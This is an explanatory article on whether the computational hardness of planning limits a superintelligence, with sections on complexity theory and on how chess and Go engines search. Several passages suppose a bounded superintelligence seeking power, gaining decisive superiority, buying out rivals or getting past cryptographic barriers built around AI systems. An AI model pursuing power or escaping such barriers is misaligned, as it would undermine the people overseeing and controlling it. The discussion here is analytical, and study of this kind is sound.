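# Superhuman play in unsolved games as evidence about the limits of superintelligent planning

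## The argument from intractable planning and the reply from games

In computer science, planning means choosing a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The number of possible series grows very fast with their length, and no known general method finds the best plan for large problems in a usable time. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that even a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people across most domains, could not plan much better than people do. The usual counterexample is game-playing programs, which beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker without computing perfect play.

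People disagree about how much the counterexample proves. A chess program works in a closed domain, with fixed rules, a fixed set of actions and a defined goal. A machine trying to gain money or influence would work in the open world, where nobody fully knows the rules, the available actions or the other actors in advance.

### A small example

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the first player, X, has nine squares to choose from, O then has eight, and so on. All the sequences of moves that can follow from a position form its game tree, in which each possible move is a branch. The tree from the empty board holds 255,168 complete games, and a computer can work through all of them. It scores each finished game +1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won, then works backwards. A position with X to move gets the highest value among the positions X can reach from it, and a position with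 O to move gets the lowest value among those O can reach. The empty board gets 0, so perfect play ends in a draw.

A game is solved once someone has established its outcome under perfect play. It is weakly solved if a perfect strategy is known from the starting position only, and strongly solved if one is known from every position, as here.

In principle the same procedure would solve chess. But a tree with *b* choices at each turn and *d* turns has about *b*^*d* lines of play, and with 30 choices and 80 turns that comes to roughly 10^118. The observable universe has something like 10^80 atoms. Problems of this sort are intractable: the computation they require grows so fast with their size that exact solution is out of reach for all but small cases. (Strictly, the word applies to a family of problems of growing size and chess comes in only one, so theorists study versions of it on larger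 boards.)

A player who cannot search the whole tree is a bounded agent, with limited computation, time and information. It has to plan approximately, by partial search, estimates or habit, with no guarantee of finding the best move. For example, a noughts-and-crosses player might follow a short rule: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. The rule takes almost no computation and does well against careless opponents, but it can lose. If X takes a corner, O the centre, and X the opposite corner, the rule puts O in a third corner. X then blocks by taking the fourth, which gives X two open lines at once, and O can close only one of them. Searching the full tree would have shown that a side square was safe for O.

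The idea predates strong game programs. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, used chess to illustrate it. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, but no player can calculate them, so players examine a few promising lines and accept a move that looks good enough.

Chess uses Elo ratings to compare imperfect players with each other. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

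### The argument that hardness caps intelligence

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, set out the case against powerful AI as a chain of steps before attacking it. In slightly shortened form:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve belong to difficult complexity classes (groups of problems for which, roughly, no known method stays fast as the problem grows).
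2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.
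8. So the arrival of intelligent machines will change little in the long run.

Gwern filled in the gaps in the argument, so it would be unfair to attribute all eight steps to any of the people who have argued along these lines.

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction novelist, wrote two guest posts on a fellow novelist's blog arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself faster and faster until it has left humanity behind. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) is a friendly rebuttal. The updated text of Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* starts from computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet exact modelling still fails beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods need work that grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing intelligence scales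 the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor better by a factor of √2, or about 40%. That successor could improve on itself only by the square root of √2, or about 19%, and so on. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which is 2, so no successor would be more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

The arithmetic is right, but the square is an analogy with chemistry, and the model holds the AI's computing resources fixed. Gwern objects to the second point in particular, because an AI that needs more computation for its next improvement can acquire it. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples of a hard problem, also supports his argument less well than it once did. It has far too many possible configurations for brute-force search, but as the *Introductory Notes* (2026) to an issue of the journal *Dædalus* recount, the program AlphaFold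 learned from data to predict protein structures with experimental accuracy, and its makers released predictions for over two hundred million proteins. Exact simulation is still intractable, but AlphaFold made it unnecessary for that purpose.

Naam remains a sceptic on other grounds. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, he argues from current data on AI research that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he adds that he could be wrong.

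Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, makes a more careful version of the argument. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. Computational complexity is the last of his six arguments. He points out that even exponential improvement in machines cannot keep up with problems whose computational demands grow faster than exponentially. He concedes that much of AI consists of heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argues that the quality of heuristics is also limited, and he expects that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem, including when an approximate answer would be enough. This is harder to answer than Naam's version, since success at chess is no evidence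 against it. However, Walsh does not name such a class or show that useful planning falls into one.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published much the same list of obstacles a year before Walsh, but his conclusion was closer to "likely". In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies to the complexity argument that a system need not solve undecidable problems (those that no algorithm can settle in every case) to qualify as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also takes up Walsh's separate argument from diminishing returns. Diminishing returns limit total progress only if they diminish fast enough. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the last, so total intelligence never more than doubles. The terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also shrink, but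 their sum grows without limit. Neither man has a measurement of how fast the returns to intelligence diminish.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, notes in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. He infers that people who can push back the boundary of hard problems need not fear for their jobs, "at least for now". His argument allows for machines catching up, and in 2025 he said he thought AI would do so after a few more "miracles", according to Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025). Mathematical work has become less secure since he wrote the essay. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence*, an opinion piece that is itself sceptical of AI's reach, cites OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a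 famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

The most sweeping and most recent statement of the argument is Keith Adams's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), published on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm. It is dated April 2026, though one passage refers to "writing in 2025". Adams holds that "intelligence" has no technical definition but hardness does, so a serious discussion of AI's limits should start from hardness. He argues that intractable problems constrain any intelligence, just as they constrain people, and he finds this reassuring. His model is cryptography, where reading a message without the key means solving a hard problem.

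Cryptography is an awkward model for Adams's purpose. Its designers pick problems that are hard in the typical case, and there is no reason to expect the same of problems that arise in nature. Real attackers also seldom attack the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that the Snowden leaks showed the US National Security Agency using, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping cables, stealing keys and putting back doors into software. Adams does not discuss chess or Go, which is a strange omission in an essay on what hardness implies for clever machines.

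### The reply from games

Gwern accepts that the eight-step argument is valid but denies most of its premises. The first premise, that an agent's tasks are intractable, relies on proofs about solutions that are exact, general and worst-case, and an agent usually doesn't need a solution that is all three. A standard example of a hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Gwern notes that programs have solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 one had produced a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible length. The step from "nobody can solve large cases" to "the best agent is only slightly better" also fails, because two agents facing the same steep growth in computation can differ enormously in speed, memory and method. Gwern also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson,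 who argues that to defeat humanity, machines would need only better imperfect heuristics than the ones evolution gave us.

The argument also rests on the premise that small advantages earn small rewards, which describes competition poorly. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, a leading chess program in 2016. The 476-point gap gives the program an expected score of 0.94 per game, and Gwern puts its chance of winning a five-game match at about 99.8%. The calculation is rough because it treats every game as a win or a loss, though draws make up part of an expected score, and because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Even so, an advantage in each game does compound over a match.

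Games also supply the most direct objection. Chess and Go are intractable in the relevant sense, because no program can search either tree to the end and nobody knows how either game would finish under perfect play. Programs nevertheless far surpass human players at both. So even when no agent can solve a problem, some agents can be much better at it than others. Gwern observes that Myhrvold's own essay offers chess and Go as the most impressive things AI had done. Both games are difficult in the same way that he thought would keep mathematics out of reach. Gwern adds that by 2018, a human and a program working together did no better than the program alone.

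By itself, this counterexample refutes only a rule without exceptions. Someone who shares Walsh's view can accept it and say that approximation works well in chess but not in other problems. Games also differ in how far play can improve beyond the human level. A superintelligence could play noughts and crosses no better than a careful child, and Yampolskiy makes the same point about checkers, where more intelligence does not help once a program plays perfectly.

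The reply therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The game claim is that approximate planning is enough for decisive superiority in a game, which means beating the best human opponents so reliably, under fair conditions, that the result of a match is hardly in doubt. The open-world claim is that approximate planning is also enough for decisive superiority when a bounded superintelligence seeks power. A bounded superintelligence is far more capable than humans across most domains but still can't compute optimal plans. It seeks power when it acquires resources, influence or options because they help with many different goals.

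Several findings would count against the game claim. The best humans might already play almost perfectly, which would leave programs little room to do better. Programs might win mostly because they react faster or have information that their opponents lack, and not because they plan better. Or human players might learn to beat programs regularly by reaching positions that the programs evaluate wrongly, as X did against the rule of thumb above.

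The open-world claim could fail even if the game claim is entirely true. It would be in doubt if programs lost their strength without a simulator (a program that returns the exact result of any action and can be reset at will), if deeper planning stopped helping once the future became hard to predict, or if a moderate shortage of resources were enough to cancel a large advantage in skill. The piece in News India Times gives a historical case on the last point. Los Alamos, where the physicists of the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the project's cost by one historian's calculation, while 80% of the budget went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that the bomb needed scientists but that scientists alone could not have produced it. The case shows that a plan can need factories, which a chess program has never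 had to acquire. It does not show that planning is weak, since the plants would have had nothing to build without the physicists.

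## What complexity theorems say about games and about planning

The claim that intelligent agents face intractable problems rests on theorems in computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Most of these theorems concern the worst case, which is the longest time an algorithm takes on any input of size *n*. A running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, and exponential if it grows like 2^*n*. At *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million and 2^*n* is about 10^30.

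### Chess and Go on growing boards

By this measure ordinary chess is an easy problem. An 8 × 8 board allows a finite number of positions, so a large enough table could list the right move for each, and looking up an entry takes a fixed time. Nobody could build the table, but complexity theory ignores any fixed amount of time or memory, however large. Theorists therefore study chess on an *n* × *n* board, where each side has one king and more of the other pieces as *n* grows. They ask how long it takes to determine, for an arbitrary position, whether the player to move can force a win.

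Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same of Go under Japanese rules in 1983. EXPTIME is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in exponential time. A problem in the class is complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so generalised chess and Go have none either. Demaine and Hearn (2001), in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, count this among the few true lower bounds in complexity theory. Hardness results for problems like the travelling salesman are weaker, since they depend on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly).

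Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's theorem is about chess without the tournament rule that allows a draw after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. Bläser and Czerner (2026) recount in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that generalised chess is PSPACE-complete if it has such a limit and the limit grows polynomially with the size of the board. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly everyone in the field believes that its hardest problems need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. If the rules instead forbid any position to recur, chess becomes harder still, because a player has to keep track of the whole history of the game. Go under Chinese rules has such a ban, and its exact complexity has been open for more than 40 years. Bläser and Czerner settle it only for a version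 in which a compact circuit describes the positions that have already occurred.

The proofs also use artificial positions. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built theirs to encode computations, and they remarked that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions" from a reasonable start. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) had earlier proved a weaker hardness result for Go, and they likewise said that it had no a priori relevance to play from an empty board.

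Checkers shows that a game's complexity class tells us little about how hard the game is to solve on its standard board. Generalised checkers without a move limit is EXPTIME-complete, like generalised chess, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues computed that ordinary checkers is a draw under perfect play.

A game can have a large game tree and still be easy to play perfectly. Fraenkel's example is nim, in which players take turns to remove any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Nim with moderate piles has more possible moves than chess, but a simple rule plays it perfectly. Write the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the rows are 011, 100 and 101, and only the middle column has an odd count.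 Taking two matches from the pile of 3 makes every count even, which is a winning move. The EXPTIME theorem rules out any such shortcut for generalised chess, but nobody has proved that the 8 × 8 game lacks one.

### The arithmetic of looking ahead

The usual figure for the size of chess, 10^120 lines of play, comes from Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon assumed 30 choices on each of 80 turns, as in the earlier estimate of 10^118, but rounded each pair of moves up to 10³ possibilities. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. That is far too low, since his own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years. Even a machine checking 10^18 lines a second would need about 3 × 10^94 years, whereas the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

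Many lines of play lead to the same position, and Shannon estimated that chess has only about 10^43 positions. A machine that visited 10^18 positions a second would need about 3 × 10^17 years to visit each one once, and it would also have to store the results.

Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs for decades, avoids much of this work without changing the answer. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and a program scores the resulting positions from White's point of view. It checks all three replies to the first move and finds that White can count on at least +1. The first reply it checks to the second move leaves White with −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black already has one that makes this move worse for White than the first. If the same happens with the third move, the program finds the best move after scoring five positions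 instead of nine.

A full search to a depth of *d* half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) with *w* choices at each turn examines *w*^*d* final positions. In the best case, alpha-beta examines *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up and down. With *w* = 3 and *d* = 2, this is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the example. For larger depths, alpha-beta at best roughly halves the exponent, so each extra half-move multiplies the work by about √*w* on average instead of *w*. With 35 legal moves at each turn, that is about 5.9 instead of 35.

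With alpha-beta, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 5.9, so a machine a thousand times faster searches only about four half-moves deeper (5.9^3.9 is about 1,000). Without alpha-beta, it would gain two. A machine examining 10^18 positions a second would need about four minutes to search 26 half-moves ahead, which is 13 moves for each side. Halving the exponent in Shannon's number still leaves 10^60 lines, which would take the same machine around 3 × 10^34 years.

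Real programs come close to the best case, which requires looking at a good reply first. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) found that in tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello, the first move tried was usually enough to cut off the search. At positions the programs had searched deeply, this happened more than 90% of the time. Earlier reports found that four chess programs searched trees between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimal size. When the tree grows by a factor of 5.9 per half-move, even a factor of 2.2 reduces the search depth by less than half a half-move. The paper also argues that the usual minimal tree is larger than necessary, because a program can often choose between several good replies and save work by picking the one with the smallest tree beneath it. Storing positions that recur by different routes shrank the minimal chess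 tree by a further factor of 4 at a depth of nine half-moves, but even with all these savings the tree grows exponentially with depth.

Adams and Walsh are right that faster hardware increases search depth very slowly. But the calculation doesn't measure how much it helps to search four half-moves deeper than an opponent, which only actual play can show.

### Planning outside games

Planning without an opponent can be just as hard. In classical planning, the agent knows the starting situation, the effect of every action is certain, and a list of true-or-false facts describes the world. With *n* facts there are 2^*n* possible situations, and the shortest plan may pass through exponentially many of them. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars to free one from a traffic jam, is also PSPACE-complete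 when generalized to boards of any size.

Planning is even harder when the agent cannot tell which state the world is in. If it always sees the state, it can compute an optimal policy (a rule giving the action for each situation) in time polynomial in the number of states, even when its actions have chance outcomes. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that with only partial observations, the problem is PSPACE-complete, even with a time limit no longer than the number of states. The agent must prepare for every possible history of observations, and two possible observations per step give about a billion histories after 30 steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable with no time limit, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

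In the hardest of the standard cases, several agents work towards a common goal, and each must act on its own observations without knowing what the others have seen. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed that planning for even two such agents is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. As with generalised chess, a polynomial-time method is provably impossible.

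This last result applies to human organizations as well as machines, since any company or army consists of agents with separate observations and a more or less common goal. A group of AI systems that pooled everything they observed would instead face the single-agent problem, which is easier in the worst case, though still hard. Every other theorem here also applies to people, who manage companies and armies without solving any of these problems optimally.

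### Ways round a worst-case theorem

Gwern uses sorting to illustrate the gap between worst and typical cases. Quicksort can take about *n*² steps on an unlucky list, while merge sort never needs more than roughly *n* log *n*. For a million items, that is 10^12 steps compared with about 2 × 10^7. Quicksort is still usually faster in practice, because unlucky lists are rare. But Gwern also notes that an attacker who can choose the list can force the worst case. Good average-case performance is therefore less reassuring for an agent that has opponents, and the opponents of game programs do look for positions the programs play badly.

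Randomness can remove part of this danger. If quicksort randomly picks the items to compare the others with, no particular list is bad for it, so an attacker who can't predict the random choices can't prepare a list to slow it down. Other randomised methods sometimes give a wrong answer. If a method misses an existing solution with probability 1/4 on each run, and never reports one that isn't there, the probability that twenty independent runs all miss it is about one in 10^12.

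Accepting an approximate solution is often what reduces the computation most. Suppose a van with unlimited fuel has to deliver parcels around a region. Finding a plan that works is trivial, since the driver can deliver the parcels one at a time. Finding the shortest plan is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem. A dispatcher who accepts a route a few per cent longer than the shortest avoids nearly all of that difficulty.

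Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so it does not distinguish fast computers from slow ones or efficient programs from wasteful ones. Gwern argues that well-written code and specialised hardware can be several orders of magnitude faster than a careless implementation, which lets an agent handle noticeably larger problems. How much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size. If it grows with the square of the size, a thousandfold speed-up handles problems about 32 times as large. In chess, the same speed-up adds the four half-moves of search depth worked out above. Speed alone does little to overcome exponential growth, and Gwern's case is stronger where it relies on approximation.

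An agent can also change the problem. In Gwern's example, a warehouse robot that steers badly doesn't need better vision if someone paints lines on the floor for it to follow. A chess player can do this only to a small extent, by aiming for positions it understands. An agent in the open world has many more ways to do it. For example, if it can't predict what a rival will do, it may be able to buy the rival out. In this respect the open world is easier than a board game, though discussions of hardness seldom take this into account.

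### Planning by sampling

The best-known positive theorem for planning is in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001). A Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under chance, consists of states, a choice of *k* actions in each state, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward at each step. Each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The usual methods compute a value for every state, which is infeasible when there are too many states to list.

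The sparse-sampling algorithm plans only for the agent's current state. It needs a simulator to try actions without taking them. From the current state, it simulates each action *C* times and records the resulting states. It repeats this from each of those states, down to a depth of *H* steps. It then works backwards, calculating the value of each action as its reward plus γ times the average value of its sampled outcomes, and the value of each state as the value of its best action. The agent takes the action with the highest value and plans again at the next state.

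Kearns and colleagues proved that this policy comes within any chosen error ε of the optimum, and that the *C* and *H* required do not depend on the number of states. The algorithm uses only the average value of the possible next states, which a small sample can estimate well even though it gives a poor picture of the full range of possibilities. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well in a large country as in a small one.

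But the tree has about (*kC*)^*H* branches, which is exponential in the horizon *H*, and the constants in the guarantee are enormous. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.9, no policy can collect more than 10 in total. For an error of at most 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a horizon of 101 steps and more than 10^1,300 calls to the simulator, which is far larger than Shannon's number. A practical version would use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues also show that the exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions about the problem.

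Kearns, Mansour and Ng also have a related result for partial observation, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. They consider an agent that only has to pick a near-best strategy from a restricted set of candidates. Given a simulator, the amount of data the agent needs can be finite even if the world has infinitely many states. But the best candidate in the set may be a poor strategy.

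So for a planner with a simulator, the obstacle to good planning is having to look a long way ahead, not the number of states in itself. The planner can look less far ahead if it has an evaluation function, a rule or network that estimates how good a position is without playing it out. In the discounted model, if the estimates are wrong by at most δ, an exact search of *h* steps reduces the error in the value of the current state to at most γ^*h* × δ. With γ = 0.9, ten steps cut this maximum error to about a third of δ. A good enough evaluation function therefore replaces much of the search, but no theorem guarantees that one exists or that a program can learn it.

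### When almost right is worth nothing

Some problems are hard even to approximate. One is the travelling salesman problem when the "distances" can be any numbers. Suppose a map of *n* cities has roads between only some pairs. Deciding whether a round trip along those roads can visit every city exactly once is NP-complete, so a fast method for it exists only if P = NP. Now suppose every existing road has length 1 and every missing road has length 1,000*n*. The best tour has length *n* if the round trip exists, and is longer than 1,000*n* if it doesn't. A fast method that always came within a factor of 1,000 of the best tour would therefore also solve the original problem. The same argument works for any other factor. It doesn't apply to real distances, where a direct route is never longer than a detour, and simple methods guarantee a tour at most one and a half times the best length.

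Planning has such cases too. Madani, Hanks and Condon's undecidability result extends to approximation. With partial observation and no time limit, no algorithm can always estimate the best achievable chance of success to within a useful margin. Walsh expected such a class of problems to exist but did not name one. This is a worst-case result, though, and nobody has shown that the planning problems that would matter to a power-seeking machine resemble the ones in the proof.

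Cryptography is a stronger example for the sceptical side. Keys are commonly 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. A machine testing 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all. With a good cipher, a key that is right in 127 of its 128 bits still produces gibberish, so the attacker can't tell how close the guess was. A machine a thousand times faster could search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time, so a 128-bit key would still be out of reach. Adams suggests building barriers around AI systems out of problems like this, and if the only way past the barrier is to guess the key, a bounded superintelligence couldn't get past it either.

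Chess is different because partial progress helps against an opponent who also makes mistakes. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect who would look at the pieces and immediately either agree to a draw or have one of them resign. For these players, every position is a win, a loss or a draw, and the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one move. Between players who make mistakes, an extra pawn helps, and an extra queen helps much more.

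Shannon saw that this was true of many tasks besides chess. He wrote that solutions to the problems he had in mind "are not merely right or wrong" but range in quality from best to worst, and he gave the design of electrical filters as an example. He also pointed out that Edgar Allan Poe had made the opposite mistake in writing about a famous chess automaton. Poe correctly concluded that there was a man inside, but he argued badly from the automaton's occasional losses, assuming that a machine able to win sometimes could as easily be made to win always.

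How a problem's hardness affects a contest depends on whether partial progress towards the optimum is useful. In chess and delivery routing it is, so an agent can be far from optimal and still far ahead of its rivals. Partial progress towards finding an encryption key is useless, so a much better agent fails along with a much worse one. Complexity classes don't separate these two kinds of problem, since the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard with both real and arbitrary distances.

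Many plans in the open world have all-or-nothing outcomes, but a planner can become more likely to succeed without becoming optimal. Suppose a plan has twenty steps that must all succeed, so that nineteen successes are worth no more than none. If the steps are independent, a planner who gets each one right 90% of the time completes the plan 12% of the time, and one who gets each right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time.

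## How programs win at chess and Go without solving them

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. For most of a game it cannot calculate how the game will end, so it searches a limited number of half-moves ahead, estimates the value of the positions where it stops, and treats those estimates as final results. It then works backwards from them, as in noughts and crosses. Programs of this kind overtook the best human chess players around the turn of the century. Go needed a different kind of search, and programs did not overtake the best human players until 2016.

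### Searching to a limited depth

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the parts of Stockfish 8, an open-source engine that won the main computer championship in 2016. It picks a move roughly like this:

1. It searches all its moves to a shallow depth, then searches again slightly deeper, and so on until its time runs out. Each search shows which moves look best, and trying those first lets alpha-beta skip more of the next search.
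2. Where a line reaches the depth limit, the engine checks for unresolved captures and checks, and plays those out before it evaluates anything. Otherwise a line ending with a queen taking a defended pawn would count as winning a pawn, when the opponent is about to take the queen.
3. It evaluates the resulting quiet position by adding up features such as material, mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. For example, an extra pawn might add 1.0 and an exposed king subtract 0.6, for a total of +0.4.
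4. It passes the values back up the tree and plays the move with the highest value.

Alpha-beta never changes the result of a search, but Stockfish also uses shortcuts that can. In one, the engine tests a position by letting a player pass. If the position is still very good for that player after the opponent's free move, the engine stops searching there, on the assumption that some real move would be at least as good. This assumption is wrong in the rare positions where every move does harm, so the engine tries to detect them. It also searches unpromising moves less deeply than promising ones. An engine can therefore go wrong by misjudging a position or by not searching an important line deeply enough.

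IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had mostly the same parts, but special hardware did much of the work. According to its builders' paper, *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the machine's 480 chess chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match. A three-minute search covered all lines to a depth of about 12 half-moves. With 35 choices at each turn, there are 3.4 × 10^18 lines of that length, and checking them one at a time would have taken the machine about 850 years. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering needs to check only about 3.7 billion of them, and Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes.

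Deep Blue used part of its search capacity to follow forcing lines much further than others, because strong human players calculate such lines more deeply than any uniform search could. In tests on a smaller version of the machine, some of these lines reached an estimated 40 half-moves. The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn. After Kasparov beat an earlier version in 1996, the builders more than doubled the number of chips. But they already considered the search good enough, and spent most of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function.

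Stockfish still searches with alpha-beta, but a small neural network now evaluates the positions. The developers removed the last of the handcrafted evaluation in 2024, with Stockfish 16.1. The network is fast because a move changes only a few squares, so the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions a second. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions. Their scores came from a strong network built for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses a different and slower kind of search.

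### Searching with a policy and a value network

Alpha-beta had never worked well in Go. A game has about 150 turns with about 250 moves at each, so the game tree has around 10^360 lines, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned one. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its two main networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to reach the end of the game.

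The policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of it by self-play, in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same outcome. Training it instead on one position from each of 30 million self-play games largely solved the problem.

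AlphaGo combines the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which starts with only the current position and builds up a tree through thousands of simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each turn it picks the move with the highest value of *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*T* / (1 + *N*). *Q* is the average value of earlier simulations that went through the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. *T* is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and the constant *c* sets how much the program explores.
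2. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program can add a new position, and the policy network supplies a *P* for each move there.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the outcome from that position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a much cheaper policy chose moves for both sides until the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** The program adds one to *N* for every move on the path and includes the new estimate in each *Q*.

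The formula balances *Q*, which is higher for moves that have done well so far, against the rest of the formula, which is higher for moves that look plausible but have had few tries. When the time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), uses one network for both policy and value and leaves out the playouts. In this small invented example of its search, values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, *c* is 1, and the program has run 25 simulations on a position with three legal moves.

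| Move | *P* | *N* | *Q* | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 19 | +0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

B has the highest total, so the next simulation plays B. It chooses the opponent's reply by the same rule, with the values reversed, and continues until it reaches a new position. If the network evaluates that position at +0.65 for the player who chose B, B now has six tries and an average of (5 × 0.05 + 0.65) / 6 = 0.15. Its total rises to 0.37, and the following simulation plays B again. If the averages eventually settle at +0.1 for A, +0.2 for B and −0.1 for C, 800 simulations will split into roughly 150 for A, 640 for B and 10 for C. The program plays B, although the policy network gave A twice the probability.

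*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows the state of AlphaZero's search for its 30th move in a game against Stockfish, at intervals from a hundred simulations to a million. The search considered advancing a pawn to c6, but the program eventually advanced one to d5. A million simulations take about 17 seconds at AlphaZero's usual speed.

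Silver and colleagues also suggest why averaging suits a neural network better than alpha-beta does. A network can occasionally misjudge a position badly. Because alpha-beta searches for the best line, a single large error can pass up the tree and determine the move. In an average over thousands of positions, errors in different directions tend to cancel out. Stockfish's later success with a network shows that alpha-beta can work well despite such errors, at least when the network is fast.

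### How search results become training data

AlphaZero learned without human games, starting from the rules and random network weights. Its own searches produced the training data. In the invented example, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the search divided its tries among them in the proportions 0.19, 0.80 and 0.01. The search proportions are usually a better guide than the network's probabilities because they take into account what happens after each move, so training adjusts the network's probabilities towards them.

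For each position in a finished game, the training procedure tries to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

together with a penalty on large network weights. Here *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the value that the network predicted, *p* is its probability for each move, and *π* is the share of tries that the move received. Suppose the network predicted +0.1 and the player went on to win. The first part is then (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second part comes to about 1.08, and would fall to 0.54 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The next games use the adjusted network, so each search starts from better guesses and produces better targets.

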